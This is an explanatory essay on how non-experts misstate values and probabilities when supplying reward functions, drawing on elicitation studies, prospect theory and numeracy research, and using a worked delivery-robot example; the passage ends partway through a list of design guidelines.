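# Why non-experts misstate numbers and probabilities about their preferences, and what this means for reward elicitation

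## What a reward function asks of the person who supplies it

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or action of an artificial agent, such as a robot or a route-planning program. Designers build the agent to maximize the total of these numbers over time, so the numbers determine which behaviour counts as good. Someone has to supply them, and the person who best knows which behaviour is good is often the one who will live with the result, such as a patient or a driver. That person may have no training in decision theory or machine learning, which makes them a non-expert, or novice, even if they know the task better than any engineer. Reward elicitation means asking a person questions to find out their reward function, or enough of it to act on.

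Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) list its parts: the possible states, the actions the agent can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of starting in each state, the reward function, and a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, which is the average over the possible courses of events, weighted by their probabilities.

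Decision theorists use a quantity similar to this total, called a utility, which measures how much a person values an outcome on a scale that also ranks gambles by their expected value. Suppose a person prefers a clean delivery to a late one and a late one to a spilled one. Any three decreasing numbers record that ranking, such as 3, 2, 1 or 100, 99, 0. But with the first set, a late delivery is exactly as good as a coin toss between clean and spilled, while with the second it is as good as a 99% chance of clean and a 1% chance of spilled. An agent that acts under uncertainty therefore needs the strength of a preference as well as its direction. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (2012), a paper on software that adapts its interface to the user, gives this reason for eliciting utilities when most work in that field had used only rankings.

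### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a robot carries drinks across an office building. Route A takes 5 minutes and has a 10% chance of causing a spill. Route B takes 8 minutes and never causes one. The robot loses 1 point of reward for each minute and c points for a spill. Minutes and spills are the features of this reward function, and each has a weight that determines how much it counts relative to the other. Since a minute has weight 1, c can be read as a number of minutes. If c = 30, one spill is as bad as a 30-minute delay.

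The expected rewards are:

- Route A: −5 − 0.1c
- Route B: −8

The two routes tie at c = 30, where 0.1c = 3. Someone who says c is 20 gets route A (−7 against −8), while someone who says it is 40 gets route B (−8 against −9).

Suppose an office manager's true value for c is 40. The robot should then take route B, and it does so whether she says 35 or 400, so even a tenfold error does no harm. If she says 25, the robot takes route A, and she loses the equivalent of one minute on an average delivery. An error changes the robot's behaviour only when the stated and true values fall on opposite sides of the tie at 30. The loss in minutes is then the difference between 0.1c and 3, where c is the true value. Near the tie, a small error can change the route, but the loss is small. A person with a true value of 31 who says 29 loses a tenth of a minute on an average delivery, while a person with a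 true value of 100 who says 20 loses seven minutes.

The answer of 400 is harmless only as long as the routes stay the same. In another building, the spill-free route might take ten minutes longer than the risky one instead of three, and the two routes would then tie at c = 100. If the manager's true value were 40, she would want the risky route (−9 against −15), but with her answer of 400 the robot would take the spill-free route, at a loss of six minutes.

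This arithmetic reconciles two claims that seem opposed. Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, call the best policy highly dependent on the precise reward function, and *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* calls it "extremely sensitive". But Skalse and colleagues point out that there is often no need to identify the reward function uniquely, because every candidate that fits the data may lead to the same outcome. A task with many states has many ties, so a wrong number has more chances to land on the wrong side of one, but an error that crosses no tie leaves the best policy unchanged. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) makes use of this tolerance for error by seeking the least precision in the reward function that still allows a near-optimal policy.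 It uses minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best option is smallest.

Experts, too, can choose rewards that rank outcomes the wrong way. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took nine reward functions that researchers had published for self-driving cars and computed the total reward for two trips, one in which the car crashes halfway and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. They then found the crash rate at which driving and staying parked tie, using the same calculation that gave c = 30. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply, but the other eight did not.

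The same check works for the robot. If the spill-free route takes three extra minutes, a stated c implies that the person would accept a spill risk of up to 3/c to save that time, which is 10% for c = 30 and 1% for c = 300. A person who says 300 to mean "spills are really bad" may not have intended the robot to take the longer route whenever the risk is above 1%.

### Four forms of one question

A designer who wants to know which route the robot should take can ask in several ways. The table lists four of these ways, with the answers a person would give if their c were 40 and they made no mistakes.

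| Form | Question | Answer | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated value | How many minutes of delay are as bad as one spill? | 40 | c, for these routes and all others |
| Rating | How good is each route, from 0 to 10? | A: 6, B: 7 | B is better; c only with more ratings |
| Bound query | Is a spill worse than 30 minutes of delay? | Yes | c is above 30 |
| Comparison query | Which route should the robot take? | B | c is above 30, if the person weighs the 10% correctly |

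To state c, a person has to convert spills into minutes. In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) consider this kind of conversion unnatural, especially for people who are not experts in the domain. Most employees know that they prefer more holiday to less, but hardly anyone can say that 30 days are 2.5 times as good as 28. Benavent and Zanuttini give the harsher example of a medical system that needs a numerical value for a patient's death, which implies an exchange rate between deaths and cured colds. They accept that, under reasonable postulates, a numerical reward function captures what the user wants, but they don't think the user can be expected to know it. Stating c does have one advantage, which is that the software handles the 10%, so the person doesn't have to think about probability.

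Ratings look easier to give, but they require the person to use the scale evenly. Two ratings on a scale whose unit is unknown show only which option the person prefers. A third can show by how much. If the same person gives 10 to a five-minute route with no spill risk, then three extra minutes lower the rating by three points (from 10 to 7), so one point equals one minute. The spill risk lowers it by four points (from 10 to 6), so 0.1c = 4 and c = 40. This calculation fails if a point near the top of the person's scale is worth less than one in the middle, or if the scale shifts between questions. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, worry about the shift in particular, because scores can change with a person's mood, which can change with the weather.

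With a bound query, the person only has to say whether c is above or below a given number. If c lies between 0 and 100, seven answers, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find it to within one minute. The person still has to think of a spill as an amount of time. Designers can also phrase these queries as standard gambles, which involve probabilities, but *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* warns that users may find such gambles hard to picture.

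The comparison query doesn't mention c, but it is logically equivalent to the bound query, because only someone with c above 30 should take route B. A designer can move this threshold by changing the routes. The threshold is the extra minutes divided by the spill probability, so a spill-free route of 11.5 minutes tests whether c exceeds 65. However, the person, rather than the software, now has to weigh a 10% risk against three minutes. Someone who treats 10% as if it were 5% has a personal threshold of 60. If their true c is 40, they pick route A, and the designer, who can't see the misjudged probability from the choice, wrongly concludes that c is below 30.

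### How choices become numbers

To get from choices back to a reward function, a learning system needs a preference model, a formula by which it assumes that the person's reward function produces his or her choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, also called logistic. Applied to the two routes, with R for expected reward, it reads:

P(person chooses B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(B) − R(A)))

For c = 40 the difference R(B) − R(A) is −8 − (−9) = 1, and the probability is 0.73. For c = 20 the difference is −1 and the probability is 0.27. At the tie it is one half. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method popular for training agents on large tasks. It compares the method to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Likewise, the gap between two rewards predicts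 how often a person picks one option over the other. The paper applies the formula to short video clips of an agent's behaviour, summing the reward over each clip.

Suppose the manager chooses route B once. That choice has a probability of 0.73 if c is 40, 0.98 if c is 70, and more than 0.999 if c is 100. The fit keeps improving as c grows, so no finite value fits best. We can infer from one choice that c is probably above 30, but not how far above.

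The size of her preference has to come from somewhere else, and one source is inconsistency. If the manager faces the same pair on a hundred days and picks B on 73 of them, the formula gives c ≈ 40; if she picks B on 95, it gives c ≈ 59. Picking B every time would suggest a c above 60, since such a run has less than a 1% chance when c is 60, but it would set no upper limit. This is an odd way to measure a preference, because it infers strength from how often she lapses, and it works only if the formula assumes the right amount of noise. If her choices were twice as sensitive to differences in value as the formula assumes, 73 out of 100 would mean a c of about 35. Choices between routes that differ only in minutes can help calibrate the noise level.

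Comparing varied pairs of routes also provides information about the weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model for part of its work and a noiseless version for the rest, in which each choice becomes an inequality on the weights. If a person chooses B over A, c must be above 30, but it could be 31 or 3,000 until a choice between a different pair of routes narrows the range. More generally, Skalse and colleagues state that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that produce exactly the same preferences.

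Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula to allow for mistakes. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 however bad a spill is, so a single careless click distorts the estimate less. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that it is disputed whether people's choices follow any formula of this kind.

### The argument for asking for choices

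The case against asking non-experts for numbers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Novices misstate values. The number they give for c is not the one that fits what they want.
2. Novices misjudge probabilities, so questions that contain them return distorted answers.
3. Novices lose precision over a long questionnaire.
4. Therefore a designer should ask them to choose between concrete scenarios.

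Designers most often assert that reward values are hard to specify, and they less often observe people directly. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* describes precise reward specification as cognitively complex and slow, and *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* calls it hard even for an expert. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) reports interviews with people who had compared confusion matrices, tables that count a classifier's right and wrong decisions. Every subject had worked out which kind of error was worse, but none could put figures on the costs with full confidence. They agreed that comparing two tables was easier than quantifying costs directly. This is evidence about ease and confidence, but it doesn't show whether the comparisons were more accurate.

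Designers have a slightly different worry about long questionnaires. Zintgraf and colleagues fear that a user who faces too many queries will quit, and *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* raises the concern that the effort will become prohibitive. Neither is a claim that later answers are worse than earlier ones, which would need separate evidence.

Many researchers favour asking people for comparisons rather than numbers. Christiano and colleagues, who wanted non-expert users to be able to teach agents, say they chose comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their experiment comparing the two formats used computed totals in place of human scores, so it tested the learning system rather than people. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, where the scale of rewards varies a great deal, and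 neither format won consistently on Atari games. Zintgraf and colleagues hold that relative judgements are easier to express and steadier over time. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* describes comparison queries as much less demanding than writing a reward function, but offers no user data. Its sample query asks whether one reward of the first kind plus one of the third is as good as two of the second, without giving a concrete scenario. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use comparisons between imagined courses of events that differ in at most two features, guessing that this makes them easier to judge, but their answers came from simulated preferences and a language model.

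A 2006 study by Aloysius and colleagues, cited by Pommeranz and colleagues, counts against the idea that any comparison is easier than any number. Users of decision-support software accepted it less readily when it forced them to make explicit trade-offs between pairs of attributes. They felt more effort and inner conflict, and thought the system was less accurate. However, they compared attributes such as salary and holidays rather than whole job offers, so the study did not directly test concrete scenarios.

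Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if choices avoid the errors in question, and the robot example gives reasons to doubt that they do. A choice between routes A and B still includes the 10% probability. The designer can remove it by showing finished trips, such as a five-minute trip with a spill and an eight-minute trip without one, but that pair only tests whether c is above or below 3, so people with values of 20 and 40 will answer alike. To tell them apart using finished trips, the designer has to compare the trip with a spill to a 35-minute trip without one, which the robot may never make. Choices also require more questions. It takes seven well-chosen comparisons to learn what a person could state as a single value of c, and many more when no short list of features exists. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task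 and 5,500 for each Atari game, at three to five seconds each. If answers do get worse as a questionnaire grows, switching from numbers to choices makes that problem larger.

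## Questions with probabilities: the toolbar study

Including probabilities in a question lets a designer measure the strength of a preference using ordinary outcomes, without lopsided pairs such as a spill against a 35-minute trip. But the result then depends on how well the person handles probabilities.

### The standard gamble and the bound query

The classic question of this kind is the standard gamble. The designer assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome under consideration and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, the designer offers a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The person states the p at which the two options are equally good. The expected utility of the gamble is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so a single answer determines the exact utility of the outcome in between, which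 is also p.

In the robot example, the best outcome could be a clean delivery in five minutes, the worst a five-minute delivery with a spill, and the middle one a clean delivery in eight minutes. For the office manager with c = 40, the rewards are −5, −45 and −8. The eight-minute delivery is 37/40 of the way from worst to best, so its utility is 0.925. If she makes no mistakes, she says that a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good as the eight-minute delivery when the chance of a clean result is 92.5%. The designer divides the three extra minutes by the 7.5% chance of a spill and gets c = 40.

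Few people would say 92.5%. The manager might well say 90%, which gives c = 30, or 95%, which gives c = 60. Bowen Hui and Craig Boutilier's *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* describes answering such a question with confidence as practically impossible.

They prefer the bound query, in which the designer picks p and the person only says whether the gamble is better than the certain outcome. If it is, the certain outcome's utility is at most p, and if it isn't, the utility is at least p. The choice between routes A and B is a bound query with p = 0.9, because route A gives a 90% chance of a clean five-minute delivery. Someone who picks B gives the slower delivery a utility above 0.9, which means c is above 30.

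If the designer halves the remaining range with each question and p moves in steps of 0.1, three or four answers narrow the range to 0.1. Hui and Boutilier warn that the questions become harder because the two options become almost equally good. A range of 0.1 can also be less informative than it looks. In the robot example, utilities between 0.9 and 1 cover every c of 30 or more.

### Imagining the toolbars and using them

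Hui and Boutilier suspected that people answer bound queries badly when they have to imagine the options, so they compared imagined options with real ones. Participants had to make a phrase on a PowerPoint slide match a given font style, which took four changes, for example to the colour, font and size. A small toolbar could appear with icons that each applied a ready-made style. A good icon saved participants all four changes, but reading a toolbar with no useful icons wasted their time.

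The outcomes were 18 situations that differed in three features. The toolbar had one, five or ten icons, its best icon saved zero, two or four of the changes, and the task was either easy or hard. In the hard version, all the colours were shades of red and the fonts looked alike, so users needed more help. The best outcome was a single perfect icon on an easy task, and the worst was ten useless icons on a hard one. The researchers asked bound queries until they knew each utility to within 0.1.

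Thirteen people answered by imagining the options, using descriptions and screenshots. They compared a system that always shows a given toolbar with one that shows the best toolbar in, say, 70% of uses and the worst in the rest. Eight other people tried both systems before answering. For each question, they did ten tasks with the fixed toolbar and ten with the mixture, which at 70% meant seven tasks with the best toolbar and three with the worst, in random order.

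Because this was slow, the researchers also tried two mixed procedures. One group of nine had a training session and then imagined the options. Another group of eight had the same training, then answered five questions with real tasks before imagining the rest.

| Group | People | Average time | Overall test against the group that imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined the options | 13 | 30 minutes | |
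| Used the toolbars for every question | 8 | 2 hours, in two sessions | p < 0.01 |
| Training, then imagined | 9 | 30 minutes | p < 0.01 |
| Training, five questions with use, then imagined | 8 | 60 minutes | p < 0.05 |

The people who only imagined the toolbars didn't seem tired, but they sometimes contradicted their earlier answers, and the researchers often struggled to explain the questions to them. Those who used the toolbars needed little explanation but got tired early and took breaks to avoid mixing up the options. Neither mixed procedure seemed to tire people. Hui and Boutilier don't report how many contradictions or breaks there were.

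People who had used the toolbars gave most outcomes higher values than people who had only imagined them, including outcomes where the toolbar gave only partial help. One exception was a toolbar with ten icons, one of them perfect, on a hard task. People who had used it gave it a lower value, possibly because finding the right icon among ten similar ones was harder than people expected.

The statistical evidence for these differences is weak. The overall test, Hotelling's T², compares two groups on all their average utilities at once, and it showed a difference (p < 0.01). When the researchers tested each outcome separately, only one, a single useless icon on an easy task, differed at the 5% level. The best and worst outcomes always have utilities of 1 and 0, which leaves 16 to compare, and chance alone would produce about one such result. The overall test isn't very reliable either, since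 it compares those 16 averages using data from just 21 people. The researchers computed the test statistic with a pseudoinverse, a workaround for cases where the usual matrix calculation fails or becomes unstable.

Preferences varied widely, and some people saw no value in a toolbar unless its help was perfect. Each person took part in only one group, so a few unusual people in a group of eight could also shift its average noticeably.

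The mixed procedures gave a less expected result. The nine people who had only the training valued most outcomes slightly lower than those with no experience, so their answers were further from those of the full-use group. Hui and Boutilier suggest that the training was long enough to show how tedious it is to search through icons but too short to show how much work a good icon saves. The group with five hands-on questions came closer to the full-use group. No single outcome differed significantly for either mixed group, so this is at best a pattern in averages. If the pattern is real, a designer can't assume that a little experience brings answers closer to those of experienced users.

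The researchers believe the answers people gave after use are closer to their true preferences, but say their set-up doesn't allow a definitive conclusion. To show this, they would have needed an outside standard, such as which toolbars the same people kept switched on over the following month.

The design also changed two things at once. People who used the toolbars learned what they were like, and they encountered the probability as seven tasks out of ten instead of as 70%. Either change could have raised their values. Ten tasks with exactly seven good toolbars are also not quite a gamble, because the total is certain. A cautious person might turn down a 70% chance on a single try but accept seven successes in ten. Asking about the mixture is arguably better for a toolbar or a delivery robot, which acts many times, but not for a single event with serious consequences, such as surgery.

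### How people weigh a stated probability

Hui and Boutilier's study can't separate errors about outcomes from errors about probabilities, but psychologists have studied the second kind on its own. The standard account comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They recruited 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble next to seven sure amounts of money, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then did the same with seven more closely spaced amounts, to locate the one they considered as good as the gamble.

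For the median student, a 10% chance of losing $50 was as bad as a certain loss of $8, although the average loss is only $5. A 90% chance of winning $50 was worth $37, although the average gain is $45. The students acted as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Tversky and Kahneman describe this with a weighting function, which replaces the stated probability p with a weight w(p):

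w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The lower γ is, the more the curve bends. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The formula fit reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%.

Suppose an outcome has a true utility of 0.5. Someone who weighs probabilities this way finds the standard gamble as good as the certain outcome when w(p), rather than p, is 0.5. With γ = 0.61 this happens at p ≈ 0.645, so the person says about 65% and the designer records a utility of 0.65. Bound queries produce the same error. The person prefers the certain outcome to a gamble with p = 0.6, which has a weight of 0.47, but takes a gamble with p = 0.7, which has a weight of 0.53. These answers are consistent, but they lead the designer to conclude that the utility lies between 0.6 and 0.7, a range that excludes the true value.

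The same thing happens with a plain choice between the robot's routes. A spill is a loss, so γ = 0.69 applies, and a 10% chance gets a weight of about 17%. If the person distorts only the probability, the routes tie where 0.17c = 3, at about c = 18 instead of c = 30. A manager whose true c is 25 therefore picks route B, even though route A has the higher expected reward (−7.5 against −8), and the designer wrongly infers that her c is above 30.

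On these two routes, she loses half a minute per delivery from the mistake, and nobody could lose more than about 1.2 minutes. The mistake does more damage when the designer uses the inferred c elsewhere. The table shows what a designer would infer about a manager whose true c is 40 if the designer lengthened the safe route until she switched to the risky one.

| Spill risk in the question | Weight she gives it | Extra minutes at which she switches | Inferred c |
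|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 4.5 | 89 |
| 10% | 17% | 6.8 | 68 |
| 25% | 29% | 11.7 | 47 |
| 50% | 45% | 18.2 | 36 |

If every question has a 10% spill risk, her answers are consistent and the designer has no reason to doubt the figure of 68. Varying the risk would reveal the error, because the inferred c would change with it. On this curve the error disappears at a risk of about 38%, where weight and probability are equal, so questions near that risk give the smallest error for the median person.

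These results weaken the case for replacing numbers with choices. Tversky and Kahneman stress that their participants never stated what a gamble was worth to them. The researchers inferred every value from a series of choices, so the bent curve describes how people choose.

A related inconsistency appears even when the question contains no probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman offered 98 Stanford students bets on a football game against Berkeley. The students could take $10 whatever happened, or a bet that paid $10 if Stanford didn't win, $30 if it won by ten points or fewer, and nothing if it won by more. Most (64%) took the certain $10. The researchers then changed both options so that they paid nothing if Stanford didn't win. This removes the same $10 from both options, so it gives nobody a reason to switch, yet 66% now chose the option with the $30 prize. The most common pattern, chosen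 by 46%, was the safe option in the first problem and the $30 option in the second. Psychologists call this a common-consequence effect. Misreading percentages can't explain it, because the students never saw any.

### Whether a designer can correct for the curve

If everyone's curve looked like the median one, the designer could run the formula backwards and recover the true utilities. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed a correction of this kind for standard elicitation procedures. They kept expected utility as the standard for good decisions and used prospect theory to interpret what people say.

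In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) asked 99 students in Rotterdam to imagine that they were 50, had fallen ill and had 20 years left to live. In the standard gamble, the students chose between living those years in poor health and taking a gamble between full health and immediate death. They made four yes-or-no choices for each health state instead of stating a probability. The researchers also measured how each student weighted probabilities.

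Before correction, the average utilities of the three health states were 0.75, 0.71 and 0.52. Correcting for probability weighting alone lowered them to 0.64, 0.60 and 0.46. Lipman and colleagues also corrected for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, because a person who compares outcomes with the certain health state sees death as a loss. With both corrections, the utilities fell to 0.51, 0.46 and 0.32.

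The researchers could partly check these figures against the time trade-off, which doesn't involve probabilities. Students said how many years in full health were as good as 20 years in the poorer state. At first the standard gamble gave values about 0.09 to 0.13 higher than the time trade-off. After the researchers corrected both methods, the differences were no longer significant. This agreement is encouraging, but both methods could still be wrong, and the corrections depend on an assumption about which outcome people take as their starting point. The gap also remained when the researchers used Tversky and Kahneman's formula instead of each student's measured weights.

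The students' curves were much less curved than those of 1992, with a median γ of 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses. With those values, a designer would record a utility of 0.5 as 0.50, and the tie between the robot's routes would move to about 22 instead of 18. For gains, 42% of the students had curves that bent the opposite way, so a designer who applied the median correction to everyone would push these students' answers further from the truth.

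Measuring each person's curve separately avoids that problem but requires many more questions, and the answers are noisy. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gambles again on another day, the correlation between the two sets of values averaged only 0.55. In the Rotterdam experiment, 29 of the 97 students included in the analysis valued some health state below another that was worse on at least one dimension and better on none. They made this error even though they had only answered simple yes-or-no questions.

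The shape of the curve may also depend on the options in the question. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues noticed in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* that the sure amounts in the 1992 experiment were unevenly spaced. For a 1% chance of winning £400, which is worth £4 on average, the same spacing gives sure amounts of £1, £2.70, £7.30, £20, £54.20, £147.30 and £400. Five of the seven are above £4, which might lead people to overvalue the gamble.

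They had 240 members of British online panels make 126 choices each, half with the original spacing and half with seven amounts spread evenly around the gamble's average value. The original spacing reproduced the 1992 pattern. With even spacing, people avoided risk when they could gain money and accepted it when they could lose money, whether the probability was low or high. With the original spacing, 68% of judgements about unlikely losses were risk-averse, compared with 21% of all judgements about losses when the spacing was even.

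Kusev and colleagues conclude that the reversal between low and high probabilities is an artefact of the original spacing. That may go too far, since a list centred on the average value isn't neutral either and could nudge people towards the middle. But if their result carries over to the robot, people would accept the 10% spill risk too readily, and the tie would lie above 30 rather than at 18. The designer would then need to know both the direction and the size of the error for the particular set of options in the questionnaire.

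Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, are sceptical of the whole model and say it needs to explain their data much better. The figure of 18 is best read as an illustration of how large the error can be. Building it into the robot's software as a correction would be risky.

### Numeracy and the standard gamble

People also differ in how well they understand probabilities. Numeracy is skill in using numbers, especially percentages and probabilities. A typical question on the scale that *Revisiting the Open Sampling format* uses is how many of 1,000 people would be expected to get a disease if the chance is 10%. According to *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*, numeracy varies a great deal across the population, and even highly educated people can find numerical information hard to understand.

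Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2001), in *Assessing Values for Health*, tested whether numeracy affects the quality of standard-gamble answers. They interviewed 96 women aged 50 to 79, all high school graduates and about half with a college degree. Only 37% answered all three numeracy questions correctly, and 26% got none or one right. The women valued their current health using a standard gamble, a time trade-off and a rating scale (marking a point on a line). They also described their health directly. If the valuations are valid, women who report better health should give it a higher value.

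| Numeracy questions correct | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | −0.16 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| All three | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The figures are correlations between the value a woman gave and the health she reported. Among the least numerate women, those in worse health gave slightly higher values on both the standard gamble and the time trade-off, but these correlations were weak enough to be chance. Among the most numerate, the time trade-off worked fairly well (P = 0.002), but the standard gamble's correlation was still weak and could be chance (P = 0.19). These results give little reason to trust the standard gamble, even with people who are good with numbers.

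The two groups differ most clearly on the time trade-off, which contains no probabilities. This suggests that asking people to trade one quantity for another can confuse them even when no probabilities are involved. A designer who replaces a gamble with the question "how many minutes of delay are as bad as a spill?" may still confuse some of the people the gamble confused.

The study also tested the standard gamble more directly. Woloshin and colleagues asked half the women to value three imagined illnesses (breast cancer, heart disease and osteoporosis) with standard gambles and to say how much they feared each one. Among the most numerate women, 76% gave the lowest utility to the disease they feared most, compared with 35% of the least numerate (P = 0.03). A person may fear a disease without thinking it would be the worst to live with, but it's hard to see why that distinction would matter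 so much more to people with low numeracy.

The rating scale did well at every level of numeracy, but the comparison favours it. Marking one's health on a line is almost the same task as describing it, so the two should agree whatever the person's skill with numbers. Their agreement doesn't show how much a woman would give up for better health.

### Frequencies and experienced outcomes

Some researchers have looked for better ways to present the same probability. Instead of saying 10%, a designer could say that the robot spills drinks on 2 trips out of 20, or show the person 20 trips, 2 of which end in a spill. Showing the trips resembles Hui and Boutilier's procedure, except that the person watches the outcomes instead of doing the tasks.

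*The Format in Which Uncertainty Information Is Presented Affects Decision Biases* compared these possibilities. Participants made choices with probabilities shown as percentages (such as 80%), as frequencies (such as 16/20), or as 20 outcomes that appeared either one at a time or all at once. The researchers looked at two inconsistencies, the common-consequence effect (which Tversky and Kahneman's football bets illustrate) and the common-ratio effect, in which people change their choice when both probabilities shrink by the same factor. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so a person who ranks gambles by expected utility would not switch.

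Percentages made the common-ratio effect weaker and the common-consequence effect stronger. Dropping percentages may therefore reduce one inconsistency and increase the other. No format was best for both, so designers have to choose a format based on the kind of question they plan to ask. The study measured whether people's choices were consistent with each other, and someone who weighs a 10% risk wrongly every time can still be consistent.

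Frequencies have helped more in problems where people must update a probability on new evidence, such as working out how likely a disease is after a positive test. Judging a classifier's errors can also involve conditional probabilities like these. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave such problems to 342 college students and confirmed that they did better with natural frequencies, which are counts of people or events, than with single-event probabilities. But the improvement was mostly among students with high numeracy. If the same holds for preference questions, rewriting "10%" as "1 in 10" would least help the people who gave the poorest answers in Woloshin and colleagues' study. It may also help less in general, because choosing between two routes doesn't require updating a probability.

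Showing probabilities through experience also has a practical limit, because the number of trials determines which probabilities a person can see. With ten tasks per option, Hui and Boutilier could only present multiples of 10%. Showing a 1% spill risk the same way would require at least 100 deliveries, and at five minutes each, watching them in real time would take more than eight hours. Short clips, or a grid of 100 pictures with one spill, would cut this to seconds, but the person would again have to imagine most of what a spill or a delay is like.

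## Questions about relative importance: holidays and road safety

A designer who doesn't trust people to state probabilities accurately can instead ask how much each feature matters to them. Many decision aids do this. A user might rate salary 9 out of 10 and holidays 5, or divide 100 points between the two, and the software uses these numbers as weights.

But importance depends on the amounts at stake, which these questions often leave out. Suppose the office manager with c = 40 divides 100 points between spills and delay. If the slowest route takes 3 minutes longer than the fastest, she should give spills 93 points and delay 7, because a spill is as bad as 40 minutes of delay. If the slowest route takes 40 minutes longer, she should split the points equally. In practice she might give spills 70 and delay 30 just because she thinks spills are worse. Software would convert that answer to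 c = 7 if it assumed a range of 3 minutes, and to c = 93 if it assumed 40.

### Rating holidays, songs and jobs

Pommeranz and colleagues ran three studies on how people like to express their preferences. In the first, 32 people, mostly students and researchers in information technology, described their holiday preferences in eight ways. Each holiday had a location (the Mediterranean, the Alps or Scandinavia), a type (relaxation, city trip or active) and a kind of accommodation (apartment, hotel or camping), which makes 27 possible holidays.

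Participants sorted cards in order of preference, gave ratings on a nine-point scale from like to dislike, and used the AffectButton, a cartoon face whose expression changes as the user moves the mouse. The software translates the expression into three numbers, for pleasure, dominance and arousal. Participants used each method on whole holidays and on single features, such as "camping". After every task, they rated how much effort it took and how much they liked it, on seven-point scales.

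| Task | Effort | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Rate single features from like to dislike | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Rate whole holidays from like to dislike | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Rate whole holidays with the AffectButton | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Sorting all 27 holidays took the most effort, and people liked it least. Rating whole holidays took more effort than rating single features (p = 0.001), so a concrete scenario isn't necessarily easier to judge than an isolated feature. The AffectButton took more effort than the ordinary scale (p < 0.001), but people liked the two about equally. Pommeranz and colleagues guessed that people accept extra effort when a method lets them express more.

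Another task that fits that idea had participants start from a random holiday and change one feature at a time until they reached their favourite, then do the same to find their least favourite. They found this more effortful and less intuitive than sorting the features, but it was the only method to reveal that, for 34% of them, the best and worst holidays had a feature in common. For example, someone might most enjoy a city trip with a hotel in the Mediterranean and least enjoy an active camping trip there, because they like the heat only when they can escape it.

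A reward function that adds up a separate value for each feature can't represent such a person. Under that function, the best holiday combines the best location, type and accommodation, and the worst combines the worst of each. The two can share a feature only if the person is indifferent between, say, two locations, or makes a mistake. Indifference may explain some of the 34%, but questions about single features wouldn't reveal the problem, however carefully people answered them.

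The second study tested how much detail people volunteer. Forty-one people aged 11 to 58 judged 30 songs and 30 pictures of celebrities online, believing they were helping to compile an alternative top 40. They had to give each item a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a neutral response. They could then add a star rating, an AffectButton expression and free text, in that order, and stop whenever they liked. On average, they completed 2.10 of the four steps for items they liked, 1.85 for items they disliked and 1.57 for items they felt neutral about. They also gave more detail on songs and celebrities they knew, and on those whose music, books or films they owned.

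Most responses ended at the thumbs, so people usually chose not to express more. Among those who continued, slightly more stopped at the AffectButton than at the stars, but that difference could easily be chance. Everyone had the same four steps, so the study didn't vary how expressive the methods were. Designers can learn from it that people are willing to add detail mostly when they already have an opinion, but it doesn't show that expressiveness motivates them.

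In the third study, eight people with backgrounds in fields such as artificial intelligence and design tried four prototypes for entering job preferences. They chatted with a virtual job agent (secretly operated by a person), arranged sticky notes on a screen, adjusted a ready-made profile such as "career-oriented", and changed the importance of their interests on a chart while watching how well each job offer fitted. Afterwards, they designed their own interfaces in two groups. They liked seeing how their interests and preferences affected the job ranking. They also liked starting from a profile, although most had trouble finding one that fitted.

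Pommeranz and colleagues drew four guidelines from the three studies:

1. Let motivated users give more detail if they want to.
2. Consider feedback about emotions as a way to get that detail.
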